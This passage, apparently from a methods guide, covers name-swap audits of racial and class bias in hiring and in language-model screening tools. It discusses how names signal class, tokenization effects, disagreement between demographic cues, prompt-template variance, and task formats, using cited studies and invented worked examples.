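Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers might be reacting to class. Using Massachusetts birth certificates from 1970 to 1986, they calculated the share of babies with each first name in the experiment whose mothers had finished high school. Among Black babies, those named Kenya or Jamal had much better educated mothers than those named Latonya or Leroy. If employers were penalizing poor backgrounds, names like Latonya should have drawn fewer callbacks than names like Kenya. Instead, in all four groups of names, by race and sex, names associated with less educated mothers tended to draw more callbacks, although none of these correlations was statistically significant.

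They had also assigned addresses at random, and applicants from richer or better educated neighborhoods got more callbacks. If a Black name mainly suggested poverty, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than white applicants, but it did not. Applicants with common names also did not do systematically better than applicants of the same race and sex with rare names, which counts against the idea that employers were avoiding odd names.

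The mothers' education check is weaker than it looks. Each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés. At a callback rate near 6 percent, each name's rate has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, about as large as the entire racial gap, so the ranking of names is mostly noise. Birth certificates also record which families chose a name, not what employers think of it. The names were also not typical of their groups. Among white girls born in those years, 83.9 percent had mothers with a high school education, compared with 91.7 percent of those who had one of the experiment's names. For the Black names, mothers' education was below the average for Black babies, though the difference was negligible for male names.

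In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people on an online marketplace for small paid tasks what race they associated with first names from New York birth records, 80 mostly Black and 80 mostly white. Some names with the same share of Black mothers in the records differ widely in the mothers' education. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan or Jabari have Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari.

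Respondents recognized Black names more often when the names came from less educated families. They identified 91.8 percent of names as Black in the quarter with the least educated mothers, which includes DaShawn and Tanisha, and 59.5 percent in the quarter with the most educated mothers, which includes Jalen and Nia. Across all the Black first names, respondents perceived a Black person 75.0 percent of the time with no surname, 82.5 percent with a surname like Washington and 66.5 percent with a surname like Walsh.

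These differences can change an audit's result. Suppose that being perceived as Black lowers an applicant's callback rate by 4 points, and that nobody mistakes a white name for a Black one. By the division above, names from the least educated quarter would produce a gap of about 3.7 points and names from the most educated quarter a gap of about 2.4, even if employers treated everyone they believed to be Black the same way. Gaddis suspects that something like this has happened. Three teams, working at around the same time, tested how employers value degrees from for-profit colleges and reached quite different conclusions about race. The team that found no racial discrimination had signaled race by combining ordinary first names with Black surnames. The studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

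Of the 89 name-based correspondence audits Gaddis found, fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. The aud, results apply directly to only a minority of Black applicants, since 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among children of Black mothers than of white mothers.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 people gave their impressions of 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Three of the surveys asked how much education a person with each name had probably completed and how much they probably earned. Respondents placed white and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. These surveys asked about race first, which may have prompted people to think in racial terms.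 But respondents to a fourth survey, which asked only about social class, ranked the groups in the same order. On average, they put white names between middle and upper class, and Black names between middle and working class. Most of the white names ranked above most of the Black ones.

In the fifth survey, respondents also learned about the person's education. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when told that the person had finished high school or had a bachelor's degree from a state university. The difference was much smaller, but still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

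All five surveys asked people to think about what names suggest, but hiring managers aren't asked to do this. Crabtree and colleagues therefore can't say how much class perceptions contribute to the gaps found in audits. They expect the contribution to be greatest outside employment, because a résumé lists schools and jobs, while a message to a landlord often contains nothing else about the sender's class.

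### Whether inferred class is part of the discrimination

On one view, the class signal in a name belongs in the test, because assuming that Black people are poor, and treating them worse for it, may be one of the main ways racial discrimination happens. Crabtree and colleagues describe this view as seeing the class signal as a "feature, not a bug". Adjusting for class would then remove part of what the researcher set out to measure, as in Kohler-Hausmann's argument about race. On the opposite view, names are poor stand-ins for race, and researchers should look for Black and white names that suggest the same class. Crabtree and colleagues don't choose between the two.

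The reply is persuasive when the employer infers class from race. An employer who rejects an application because they learn the applicant is Black and expect a disadvantaged background has treated the applicant worse because of race. The reply is less persuasive when the employer infers class from the particular name. If DaQuan suggests a poorer family than Jabari, an audit that uses DaQuan will overstate the discrimination most Black applicants face. Choosing Emily over Carrie for the white applicant would have a similar effect, since Carries in the Massachusetts records came from less educated families. Bertrand and Mullainathan make nearly the same distinction in a footnote, writing that class is a separate explanation only if the chosen Black names suggest a lower background than the average Black person's, or the chosen white names suggest a higher one than the average white person's.

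A researcher who wants to know whether a screening tool treats applicants with Black names worse should report the whole gap. Someone who has to fix the tool also needs to know what the model is reacting to. If it is reacting to signs of poverty, an instruction to ignore race may do little, because those signs may appear elsewhere in the file.

### What language models infer from the names

A researcher can ask the model under test the same questions. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentFairBench* while building a set of name-swap tests for hiring, lending and emergency care. They used 30 full names, five for each combination of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic) and two genders. They showed each name by itself to four models from three developers and asked what the person's race, gender and social status were and how familiar the name was. They also asked ten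 volunteers about the names.

The models and the volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they differed in how often they judged the Black names to be lower status. The volunteers did so in 56 percent of ratings, one model did so for 93 percent of the names, and another, Alibaba's Qwen, did so for none. No person or model judged a white name to be lower status. The associations a name carries therefore depend on the model, and a researcher can't infer them from a survey of people or a check on another model.

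The names also differed by group in perceived birthplace and familiarity. The volunteers judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings, but never judged people with other names to be. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race. On a familiarity scale from 1 to 5, volunteers rated Black names 3.0 on average and the other two groups about 4.0.

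They also asked the volunteers how easy the names were to pronounce. The volunteers found the Black names easiest and white men's names harder than average, though the researchers had assumed white names would be easiest. Pronunciation might therefore explain the results of their hiring tests, where white men's names scored lowest in every statistically significant gap. When the researchers dropped the names with the surname Schroeder, which included the hardest one, the direction held in three of the four results. They call this weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation.

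The probe did not cover age, which may matter because many of the names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan. People named Lakisha or Brad in the birth records they used would have been in their early to mid-twenties when they sent out the résumés in 2001, and would be about 50 now. Morla and colleagues left age out of their profiles, so a model could infer it only from the name or career length.

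Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are too few to establish how Americans perceive these names. Asking a model what a name suggests is also somewhat circular, since the answer may come from the same associations that the test is meant to measure. And a model that associates a name with low status may not use that association in its decisions.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested that last point using surnames from Chile, where some are strongly linked to the upper class. It compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones, and added ten rare surnames because elite names also tend to be unusual. To measure association, the study had each of eight models distribute 100 points of probability over universities or types of school of differing prestige, given only a surname. To measure decisions, it had the models score made-up candidates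 for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, presenting the same evidence under different surnames.

Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common surnames, and all eight did so relative to rare surnames. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap in association between elite and common surnames, at 62 points, but its scores for candidates with those surnames differed by only 0.01 points. For five models, the data ruled out an effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest standardized effect but one of the weakest associations. Across the models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20.

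That correlation is weak evidence. With eight models, it would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and there was little effect on decisions for it to predict. The individual models are better evidence, because Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had very strong associations but almost no difference in scores. However, the study concerns class in Chile, and its candidates came with clear evidence of merit. A model might rely more on a surname when the file contains less information. In a name-swap test, then, a status reading shows only that class might explain a gap. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to vary class and compare the decisions.

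### Rare names and names split into pieces

Employers and models may both react to an unfamiliar name. Abdullah X found that Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates lower whenever a surname was visible, by about 3 points for elite and common surnames and 6 points for rare ones. Names are therefore worth matching on frequency in both kinds of test. Language models add another complication, because a program called a *tokenizer* first divides the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Emily may be one token and Emilee two, "Emi" and "lee".

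Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida voter records against 12 tokenizers. Among the 7,469 more common names with a clear demographic association, 47.2 percent of white names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of Black names. The share was highest for white men's names, at 64.8 percent, and lowest for Black women's names, at 12.1 percent. Even after the researchers adjusted for length and for how common the names were in Florida, Black names had less than half the odds of being a single token that white names had. A typical matched pair such as Emily and Lakisha may therefore differ in tokenization as well as in race.

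The researchers tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's internal processing. They matched 200 single-token names with names of the same race and gender that split into two or three tokens, keeping the pairs close in frequency, length and strength of racial association. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers measured how probable different adjectives were for each person at an intermediate layer. In a hiring prompt, favorable adjectives received about 2 percentage points more probability for single-token names than for the matched names. Most of the effect came from one small Qwen model, and it was much weaker in a Llama model.

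This doesn't show that tokenization biases hiring decisions, because the hiring difference had changed direction by the final layer, where the model produces its answer. Nayeem and Rafiei also say that they can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of how often a name appeared in the training text, which they could not observe. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) had studied these overlapping factors in older models such as GPT-2, and found that race, frequency and the number of tokens could each contribute to differences in how the models handled first names.

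The names differ in how they split into tokens, and the effect of this on the outcome is unknown. Using only single-token names would eliminate most Black women's names and leave an unrepresentative few. A researcher can instead record the number of tokens in each name and check whether the gap is similar among names that split the same way.

### When another cue gives another answer

A test could use perfectly chosen names and still miss how a model treats Black applicants in general, because people also reveal their race in other ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues for the same groups in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, the project with 14.8 million prompts mentioned in the first section. Their prompts were users' requests for advice from a chatbot, not job applications. The users asked whether to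 see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

The researchers signaled race and gender with a first name in the chatbot's stored notes about the user, an explicit note such as "User is a Black male", or earlier conversations by a real person from the group. For race, they also rewrote the question in African American English. They used three lists of names, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender, and two collections of past conversations. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

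For each question, they calculated how much a cue moved the model's average answer from its answer without a cue. They then correlated the shifts produced by two cues across the same questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that both cues produced the same pattern of shifts.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of past conversations, same race | 0.92 |
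| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues, same race | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

The 0.99 agreement between name lists is weak evidence that the choice of list doesn't matter, because the last row of the table shows that Black and white names also moved the answers almost identically. Much of the agreement between lists may therefore reflect how models respond to having any name in their notes. The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group it stood for. The correlation was 0.98 when only the group changed and averaged 0.66 when only the cue changed.

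Tonneau and colleagues then compared the outcomes for Black and white users directly. Names and past conversations usually produced little or no gap, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue favored Black users while another favored white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender in eight of nine. A test with a single cue found a gap in the opposite direction from most cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

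Some of those reversals may be between two differences too small to matter. Dialect had only about 5,000 prompts per type of advice, but each list of names and each collection of conversations had around a million, enough for even a tiny gap to be statistically clear. The majority of cues may also be wrong. Names rarely departed from the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations, so a test that relied on names would have missed what happened with dialect.

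The researchers found two likely reasons for the disagreement. One is that some cues convey race more clearly than others. When asked to classify the user as Black, white or unknown, GPT-5.2 and Llama chose Black in over 99 percent of cases with an explicit label for a Black user. With a Black first name, GPT-5.2 chose Black in 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama in 5 to 11 percent. With past conversations, every model chose Black in less than 2 percent of cases.

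These rates are far below the perfect recognition that Morla and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and different questions. Morla and colleagues showed the models only a full name, such as Lakisha Washington. Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name, placed it before a question about something else, and allowed the answer "unknown". A model that can identify race from a name may not do so during another task, so a manipulation check on names alone can make a cue look stronger than it is in the actual test.

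The other reason is that the cues change the text in ways unrelated to race. Past conversations make the prompt longer and more complex, while the dialect version has simpler sentences by a standard readability formula. OLMo2's results show that such changes can matter by themselves. When the researchers asked it to identify users' race, it never classified a user as Black from the dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than any other model's did. A fair comparison is also harder to find for dialect than for names, because standard English is not distinctively white in the way that the name Emily is.

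*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how language models responded to text in African American English and in standard English, without stating the speaker's race. The models' associations with speakers of the dialect were prejudiced and affected their decisions about people. These associations did not match what the models said about African Americans when race was explicit, so a model can give acceptable answers when race is obvious and still treat people worse for how they write.

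Name-swap tests can miss bias against dialect in hiring tools that read cover letters or interviews. Gaebler and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in their interview transcripts but left the rest of each applicant's speech alone, as a test of names should. If a model marked down a Black applicant's dialect, it would have done so in all eight versions of the file, and comparing the versions would not have revealed it.

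### Separating race from class in the design

The most direct way to find out whether class explains a gap is to vary class separately from race. This requires four sets of names: white and Black names that suggest a higher class, and white and Black names that suggest a lower one. Suppose that 80 percent of the white names and 20 percent of the Black names in an ordinary list suggest a higher class. The table gives invented yes rates for three models that would look the same in an ordinary name-swap test.

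| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, higher-class name | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Black, higher-class name | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| White, lower-class name | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Black, lower-class name | 50% | 52% | 52.5% |
| All white names in the ordinary list | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| All Black names in the ordinary list | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| Gap in the ordinary list | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
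| Gap between higher-class names | 0 | 3 points | 0 |
| Gap between lower-class names | 0 | 3 points | 7.5 points |

For Model 1, the rate for white names in the ordinary list is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 percent, and the rate for Black names is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 percent. The whole gap comes from class, so it disappears when we compare names of the same class. In Model 2, half of the gap remains in that comparison. Model 3 penalizes a lower-class name only if it is also a Black name, so adjusting for class and reporting one average would hide the fact that the entire penalty falls on lower-class Black names. Researchers should therefore report the four rates separately.

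Gaddis found that people often fail to recognize the Black names of educated families as Black, and a model might too. If Model 2 recognized only 60 percent of the higher-class Black names as Black, the 3-point gap between higher-class names would shrink to 1.8 points, and class would seem to explain more of the racial gap than it does. Researchers who stratify by class therefore need to check how clearly each set of names signals race. Black and white names that match on class are also scarce, since most white names in the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues ranked above most Black ones, and the names that overlap may be unusual in other ways.

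A researcher can avoid searching for such names by stating the applicant's background in the file. Every applicant could have the same degree and parental occupation, or the researcher could vary these along with the name. But the surveys showed that a stated degree reduces the class difference without removing it, and Dafoe and colleagues found that stating some details has little effect on beliefs about unrelated ones. A prestigious degree may also make a candidate so strong that the answer would be yes with any name, and a college can itself signal race.

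Using many names per group protects against the peculiarities of any one of them. It also affects how certain the result is. Suppose that names within a group differ in their effect on the yes rate, with a standard deviation of σ. If the researcher draws J names at random for each of two groups, the choice of names alone gives the gap a standard error of

σ × √(2 / J)

With σ at 2 points and five names per group, this is about 1.3 points, for a margin of roughly 2.5 points either way. That is more than the 2.12-point gap Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. With 50 names per group, the margin falls to 0.8 points. Adding more files doesn't reduce the margin, since the same few names would appear on all of them. A statistical model with *name-level random effects* treats the names as a sample from a larger population and estimates σ from the data. An analysis that counts every answer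 as independent will understate the uncertainty about names outside the list. In a field audit, more names per group means fewer résumés under each. A language model can judge every file under every name, so the extra work is mainly running more prompts and checking a longer list.

Those manipulation checks should use the model under test and the full prompt, including the file. They should ask about class, age and birthplace as well as race, and allow "unknown" as an answer. They should preferably run in separate sessions, so that a question about race can't influence the decision. Even if the checks find no problem, they are limited evidence, because a model's answer about a name may not reflect what affects its decisions, as OLMo2's response to dialect suggests.

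Adding a second cue tests whether the model is responding to the group or only to the names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using cues that people really use, and reporting a separate result for each cue and the range across them instead of a single pooled figure. However, every new cue brings its own confounds. An explicit label signals little else, but few applicants would write one on a résumé, while dialect is realistic but alters the text that the model is supposed to judge. If names and dialect both put Black applicants at a disadvantage, the result is much less likely to be an accident of the chosen names. If the results differ, the researcher can report how the model responds to each cue but can't justify a single figure for race.

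## Writing the prompt and varying its wording

One employer might tell a model to screen an application, and another might ask how suitable the candidate is. A single prompt template is therefore only one sample of the instructions employers might write, much as one résumé layout is one sample in a field audit. Field audits cover a wider range of employers than a name-swap test with a single template, which covers one set of instructions however many applications it uses. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, answered more than 1,300 advertisements, so their average covers many employers' ideas of a good candidate.

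Gao and colleagues used the same prompt for every profile and all 14 models. They report a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points. They calculated the interval by resampling the job advertisements, so it estimates how much the gap would vary with other advertisements, but not with other prompts. They conclude that a model's bias depends partly on how people prompt it, though a test with one prompt can't show this.

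### The gap under one template and the average gap

Let Y be the model's probability of saying yes to file i under template t. Let g be 1 if the file has a white name and 0 if it has a Black name. Then

Y = μ + αᵢ + φₜ + (β + γₜ) × g + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the strength of the file, and φₜ is how lenient the template makes the model toward everyone. The average gap over all templates is β, γₜ is how much the gap under template t differs from it, and ε is whatever remains. Both versions of a file go through the same template, so φₜ cancels when we subtract one answer from the other. The gap under template t is β + γₜ.

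A setting can greatly change a model's answers without changing the gap between groups. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, models gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Yet none of the study's 1,386 comparisons between patient groups in that panel of models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers used a single prompt, so this variation didn't come from wording, but a change of template can likewise shift the answers without shifting the gap.

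The table gives invented yes rates for one model under five templates.

| Template | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0% | 59.0% | 3.0 points |
| B | 48.5% | 48.0% | 0.5 points |
| C | 70.0% | 71.5% | −1.5 points |
| D | 55.5% | 53.0% | 2.5 points |
| E | 40.5% | 40.0% | 0.5 points |
| Average | 55.3% | 54.3% | 1.0 point |

Suppose a researcher writes only template A and tests 24,000 matched pairs. The margin of error would be about 0.3 points, as in Gao and colleagues' test, so the researcher would report a gap between 2.7 and 3.3 points. The average over the five templates is 1.0, far outside that interval. A researcher who wrote only template C would report an equally precise gap in favor of Black names. Testing more files would narrow both intervals without bringing them closer to the five-template average.

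If the five templates are a random sample of what employers write, the uncertainty is much larger. The gaps have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so their average has a standard error of 1.8 / √5, or 0.8 points. With so few templates, the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.2 points, so the researcher can't be sure of the direction of the average gap.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this problem using language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people normally vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. With one judge and one prompt, intervals that should have contained the right value 95 percent of the time did so only 78 percent of the time at 2,000 comparisons. They contained it more often at 100 comparisons, when they were wider. The right value was an average over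 three judges and five prompts, so the choice of judge contributed to the error too.

None of this applies to a test of one employer's tool, because that test examines the employer's own prompt, and γₜ is part of what it measures.

### Changing what the prompt tells the model

Two early studies used many templates, but mostly to vary the information in the prompt. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 and other models of its time for numerical advice about a named person. The questions included what to offer for the person's bicycle, car or house, how likely the person was to win an election or a chess match, and what starting salary to propose. They put 40 names into 42 templates and repeated each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers.

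The 42 templates covered 14 situations, each written at three levels of detail. The first level gave no background. The second added a description, such as a bicycle's make and year or an applicant's years of experience. The third also gave a relevant number, such as the bicycle's price-guide value of $500 or the applicant's previous salary.

When the prompt gave no background, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for bicycles and cars if the seller had a Black name. Adding the number made the offers almost identical. Adding the description reduced the gaps for bicycles and cars, but for houses it produced a racial gap and reversed the gender gap. Some of GPT-4's answers about houses included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighborhood with higher prices per square foot.

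The study used only one wording of each situation at each level, so it doesn't show how much paraphrasing matters. But its results show that a test should give the model the same kinds of information as the real tool. If an employer's prompt includes previous salaries, a test that leaves them out may find a gap that the tool doesn't have. Including them can hide a different problem, because both versions of a matched file list the same previous salary. Real groups of applicants may have been paid differently, and a model that stays close to previous pay would carry that difference into its offers.

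*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* used 820 templates to request e-mails telling applicants whether they had got the job. The researchers wrote one request and had ChatGPT paraphrase it four times. They combined the five wordings with 41 job settings and four levels of qualification, one of them unstated. The prompts didn't specify the decision, so the model had to make it. The table shows how often Llama2-13b, a model from 2023, accepted women with white names and women with Black names.

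| Stated qualification | White women | Black women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 33.0% | 34.8% | −1.8 points |
| "Highly qualified" | 62.7% | 61.0% | 1.7 points |
| "Somewhat qualified" | 37.2% | 33.1% | 4.1 points |
| "Not qualified" | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 points |

One added sentence reversed the gap. The four rows average about 1 point in favor of white women, which describes none of them well. The researchers concluded that the models' responses to race and gender may be idiosyncratic and sensitive to the prompt. But they pooled the results over the five paraphrases, so their figures show the effect of changing the stated qualifications but not of rephrasing alone.

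### Changing only the words

Gaebler and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing alone by having GPT-4 translate their hiring prompt into a foreign language and back. This produced four new versions, with "educator" in place of "teacher" and "suitability" in place of "fit". When they reran the test on GPT-3.5, the race and gender effects varied only slightly more than estimation error alone would explain. This is good evidence that the original result didn't depend on a few particular words, but weaker evidence about the range of prompts employers write, because a back-translated prompt keeps the original's structure and criteria.

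Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models in *BiAxisBias* with 200 statements of stereotypes instead of job applications. They asked whether the model agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings at temperature zero. The answer changed at least once in 17.1 percent of cases. Some of those changes would have happened without rewording. On a smaller set of statements, three different wordings changed 10.5 percent of the answers on average, while sending the identical prompt three times changed 6.3 percent, so rewording added about 4 percentage points.

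The share of statements a model endorsed still differed by 5 to 14 points between the wordings with the highest and lowest rates. This is a difference in level, like φₜ in the model above. A wording that makes a model more agreeable in general raises the endorsement rate but may leave the gap between two names unchanged, so we can't use Gan and colleagues' figures to estimate how much a callback gap would move.

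Other apparent wording effects come from the form of the answer. Messing gave models a multiple-choice exam under four versions of the instructions, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. A fifth version left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Including that version and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of error variance from 2.7 to 70 percent. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also reports that when humans graded models' answers, correctness barely varied across 12 templates.

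These results are only partly reassuring for name-swap tests. Good models tend to answer exam questions correctly however they are worded, but there is no correct answer about a borderline job applicant. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) found in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* that the ranking of models on social bias changed with the prompt. However, their prompts differed in more than wording, since some included worked examples or instructions to avoid bias.

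A small edit to a prompt can also change what the test measures. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts asked for the word that came to mind and others for the "gendered pronoun", and only some contained an explicit instruction. In most of the models, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another on average, generally away from "he" and toward "they". A template that mentions gender or race is therefore a different test, and researchers shouldn't average its results with those from templates that don't.

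### A wording effect that came from the sample

Vohra and Ravikiran had a different problem in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They asked five current models to rate job applications from 1 to 5 under names signaling different groups. In the main test, they put 40 names on each of 12 applications, so every group had the same applications. They also wrote two paraphrases of the instruction in advance but tried each on only 120 of the 480 combinations.

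Under the original wording, the average rating was 3.20 for Black names and 3.15 for white names. Under the first paraphrase, it was 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for white names, and the second paraphrase gave nearly the same figures. In separate regressions for each paraphrase, the race contrast was −0.32 points for the first and 0.01 for the second. Taken at face value, changing a few words turned a slight advantage for Black applicants into a sizable penalty.

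The cause was how the researchers had assigned the names. As a simplified example, suppose the 40 names repeat in the order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, and the researcher pairs them with the 12 applications in order, restarting each list when it runs out. The first application gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, then 9, 21 and so on. Those positions differ by multiples of four, because 12 and 40 are both divisible by four, so all of those names are white. The second application gets only Black names.

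The actual schedule had the same kind of flaw and gave Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications that the paraphrase test paired with Black names averaged 2.96, and those it paired with white names averaged 3.39. This 0.43-point difference accounts for essentially all of the 0.42-point difference in the first paraphrase's ratings.

The apparent sensitivity to prompt wording was a sampling error in the audit. When the researchers compared wordings on the same applications, the estimated effect of rewording on the race contrast fell to −0.01 for the first paraphrase and −0.02 for the second. When they reran the test with an equal number of names from each group on every application, the estimates were 0.01 and −0.01.

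The same mistake is easy to make whenever a paraphrase check covers only a subset of the files. A researcher can prevent it by testing every file chosen for a new template under every name. It also helps to compare the groups' average scores in the subset under the original wording. If those differ by more than they did in the full test, the subset is unbalanced.

The corrected result doesn't rule out an effect of wording. For the first paraphrase, the interval for the effect of rewording runs from −0.07 to 0.06 points. The advantage for Black names in the main test was only 0.047 points, so a paraphrase could have doubled or eliminated it without the researchers detecting the change. Both paraphrases were also short and close to the original.

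### Choosing the templates

A researcher testing one company's tool should use the company's exact prompt and settings. Claims about how a model treats applicants in general should be tested with templates from as many real deployments as the researcher can access. Real prompts often describe the company as well as the job, and such details can bring back a gap that a barer prompt doesn't show. Paraphrases written by a language model are an easy supplement, but they vary only the wording of one person's idea of the task.

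The average also depends on how the researcher weights the templates. Gan and colleagues weighted all their conditions equally and note that this reflects coverage, not how often people use each condition. If most employers copy a vendor's default prompt, an estimate of what applicants experience should give that prompt more weight.

Messing counts templates as versions of one measurement only if they have the same task and criteria, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Two employers' real prompts will often differ on several of these. A researcher can still test both but should treat them as separate conditions. The same applies to larger changes, such as asking for a ranking instead of a rating.

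Researchers should choose the list of templates before seeing any results, because choosing afterward can badly bias the finding. Suppose the gaps vary between templates with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as in the invented example. A company that tried five templates and published only the one most favorable to it would, on average, understate the gap by about 2.1 points. Messing describes a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, where Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and published only the top scorer.

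### How many templates a test needs

The answer depends on how much the gap varies between templates. Suppose a researcher has M matched pairs, each with a different file, and divides them at random among T templates. The standard error of the average gap is

√(σ_γ² / T + σ_D² / M)

where σ_γ is the standard deviation of the gap between templates and σ_D is that of the difference within pairs. If about 6 percent of pairs get different answers, as in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, σ_D is about 24 points. The table shows the resulting margin of error for 24,000 pairs, treating both standard deviations as known.

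| Templates | Pairs per template | Margin if σ_γ is 1.8 points | Margin if σ_γ is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 4,800 | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 2,400 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 30 | 800 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 240 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

Every row uses the same number of answers, so the only extra work needed for more precision is collecting templates. Thirty templates are far better than five if wording matters a lot, but even 100 are only slightly better than five if it matters little.

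Gan and colleagues found the same pattern in real answers. They drew 200 answers per model from their full set and measured how much the resulting bias score differed from the full-set score. The average error was 10.6 points when all 200 answers came from one template, 6.3 when they were spread over four conditions, 3.8 over nine and 1.9 over 18. The conditions differed in task, assigned role and tone as well as phrasing, so varying the phrasing alone would probably reduce the error less.

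A researcher can estimate σ_γ from a pilot study, which Messing recommends running before the main test. The pilot can't be too small. With 200 pairs per template, each template's gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the measured gaps would vary by about that much even if the wording had no effect. The researcher has to subtract this sampling variance from the observed variance to estimate how much is due to the templates.

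### What to report besides the average

Readers need the text of every template, the gap under each one, σ_γ, and an interval for the average gap that accounts for σ_γ. They also need each template's yes rate, because although leniency cancels out in the model above, a gap in yes-or-no answers can depend on how far the files are from the threshold. Finally, they need the share of unusable answers for each template and group, since frequent refusals for one group could create or hide a gap.

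An average gap near zero across templates can mean that no template produced a gap, or that some produced large gaps in opposite directions. The distinction matters to applicants because an employer will probably use only one template.

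## Choosing the task format, and whether the model recognises a test

A screening tool can ask a model for a score, a yes or no, a ranking of several applicants, or a division of money among them. The same small preference can produce gaps of very different sizes in these formats. Suppose a model places every file on an internal scale from 0 to 100 and adds half a point for a white name. The table shows the gap this would cause in each format, assuming the files judged one at a time are spread evenly over the scale.

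| What the model returns | Gap caused by the half point |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 5, one file at a time | 0.02 rating points |
| A yes or no, one file at a time | 0.5 percentage points |
| A ranking of two identical files, no ties allowed | One full position, in every pair |
| A ranking of two files that are five points apart | None |
| A division of $10,000 between two identical files that score 60 | About $41 |

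The half point changes a rating only if the file's score is just below a boundary between two ratings. When the model has to rank identical files without ties, the same half point puts the white applicant first every time. Gao and Kreiss saw a milder version of this in their pronoun experiments. When they changed the prompt, the models' choices of pronoun shifted more than the pronouns' probabilities did, because a small shift in probability can change which pronoun is most likely.

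The example also assumes that a model judges a file the same way whether it sees the file alone or next to others. That may be wrong, because a model that sees several candidates in one prompt can compare them and respond to their order.

### One application per employer or several

Economists face a similar choice when they decide how many applications to send to each employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four. Sending several yields more data per vacancy and lets the researcher compare one employer's responses to different applicants. But the applications may affect one another, and the employer may notice something odd.

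Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, used data from several existing experiments and found that fictitious applicants got more callbacks when they happened to compete with stronger fictitious applicants. This is the opposite of what we would expect if applicants crowded each other out of a limited number of interviews. Phillips suggests this may be because an employer who receives some weak applications thinks less of the whole pool and advertises again elsewhere.

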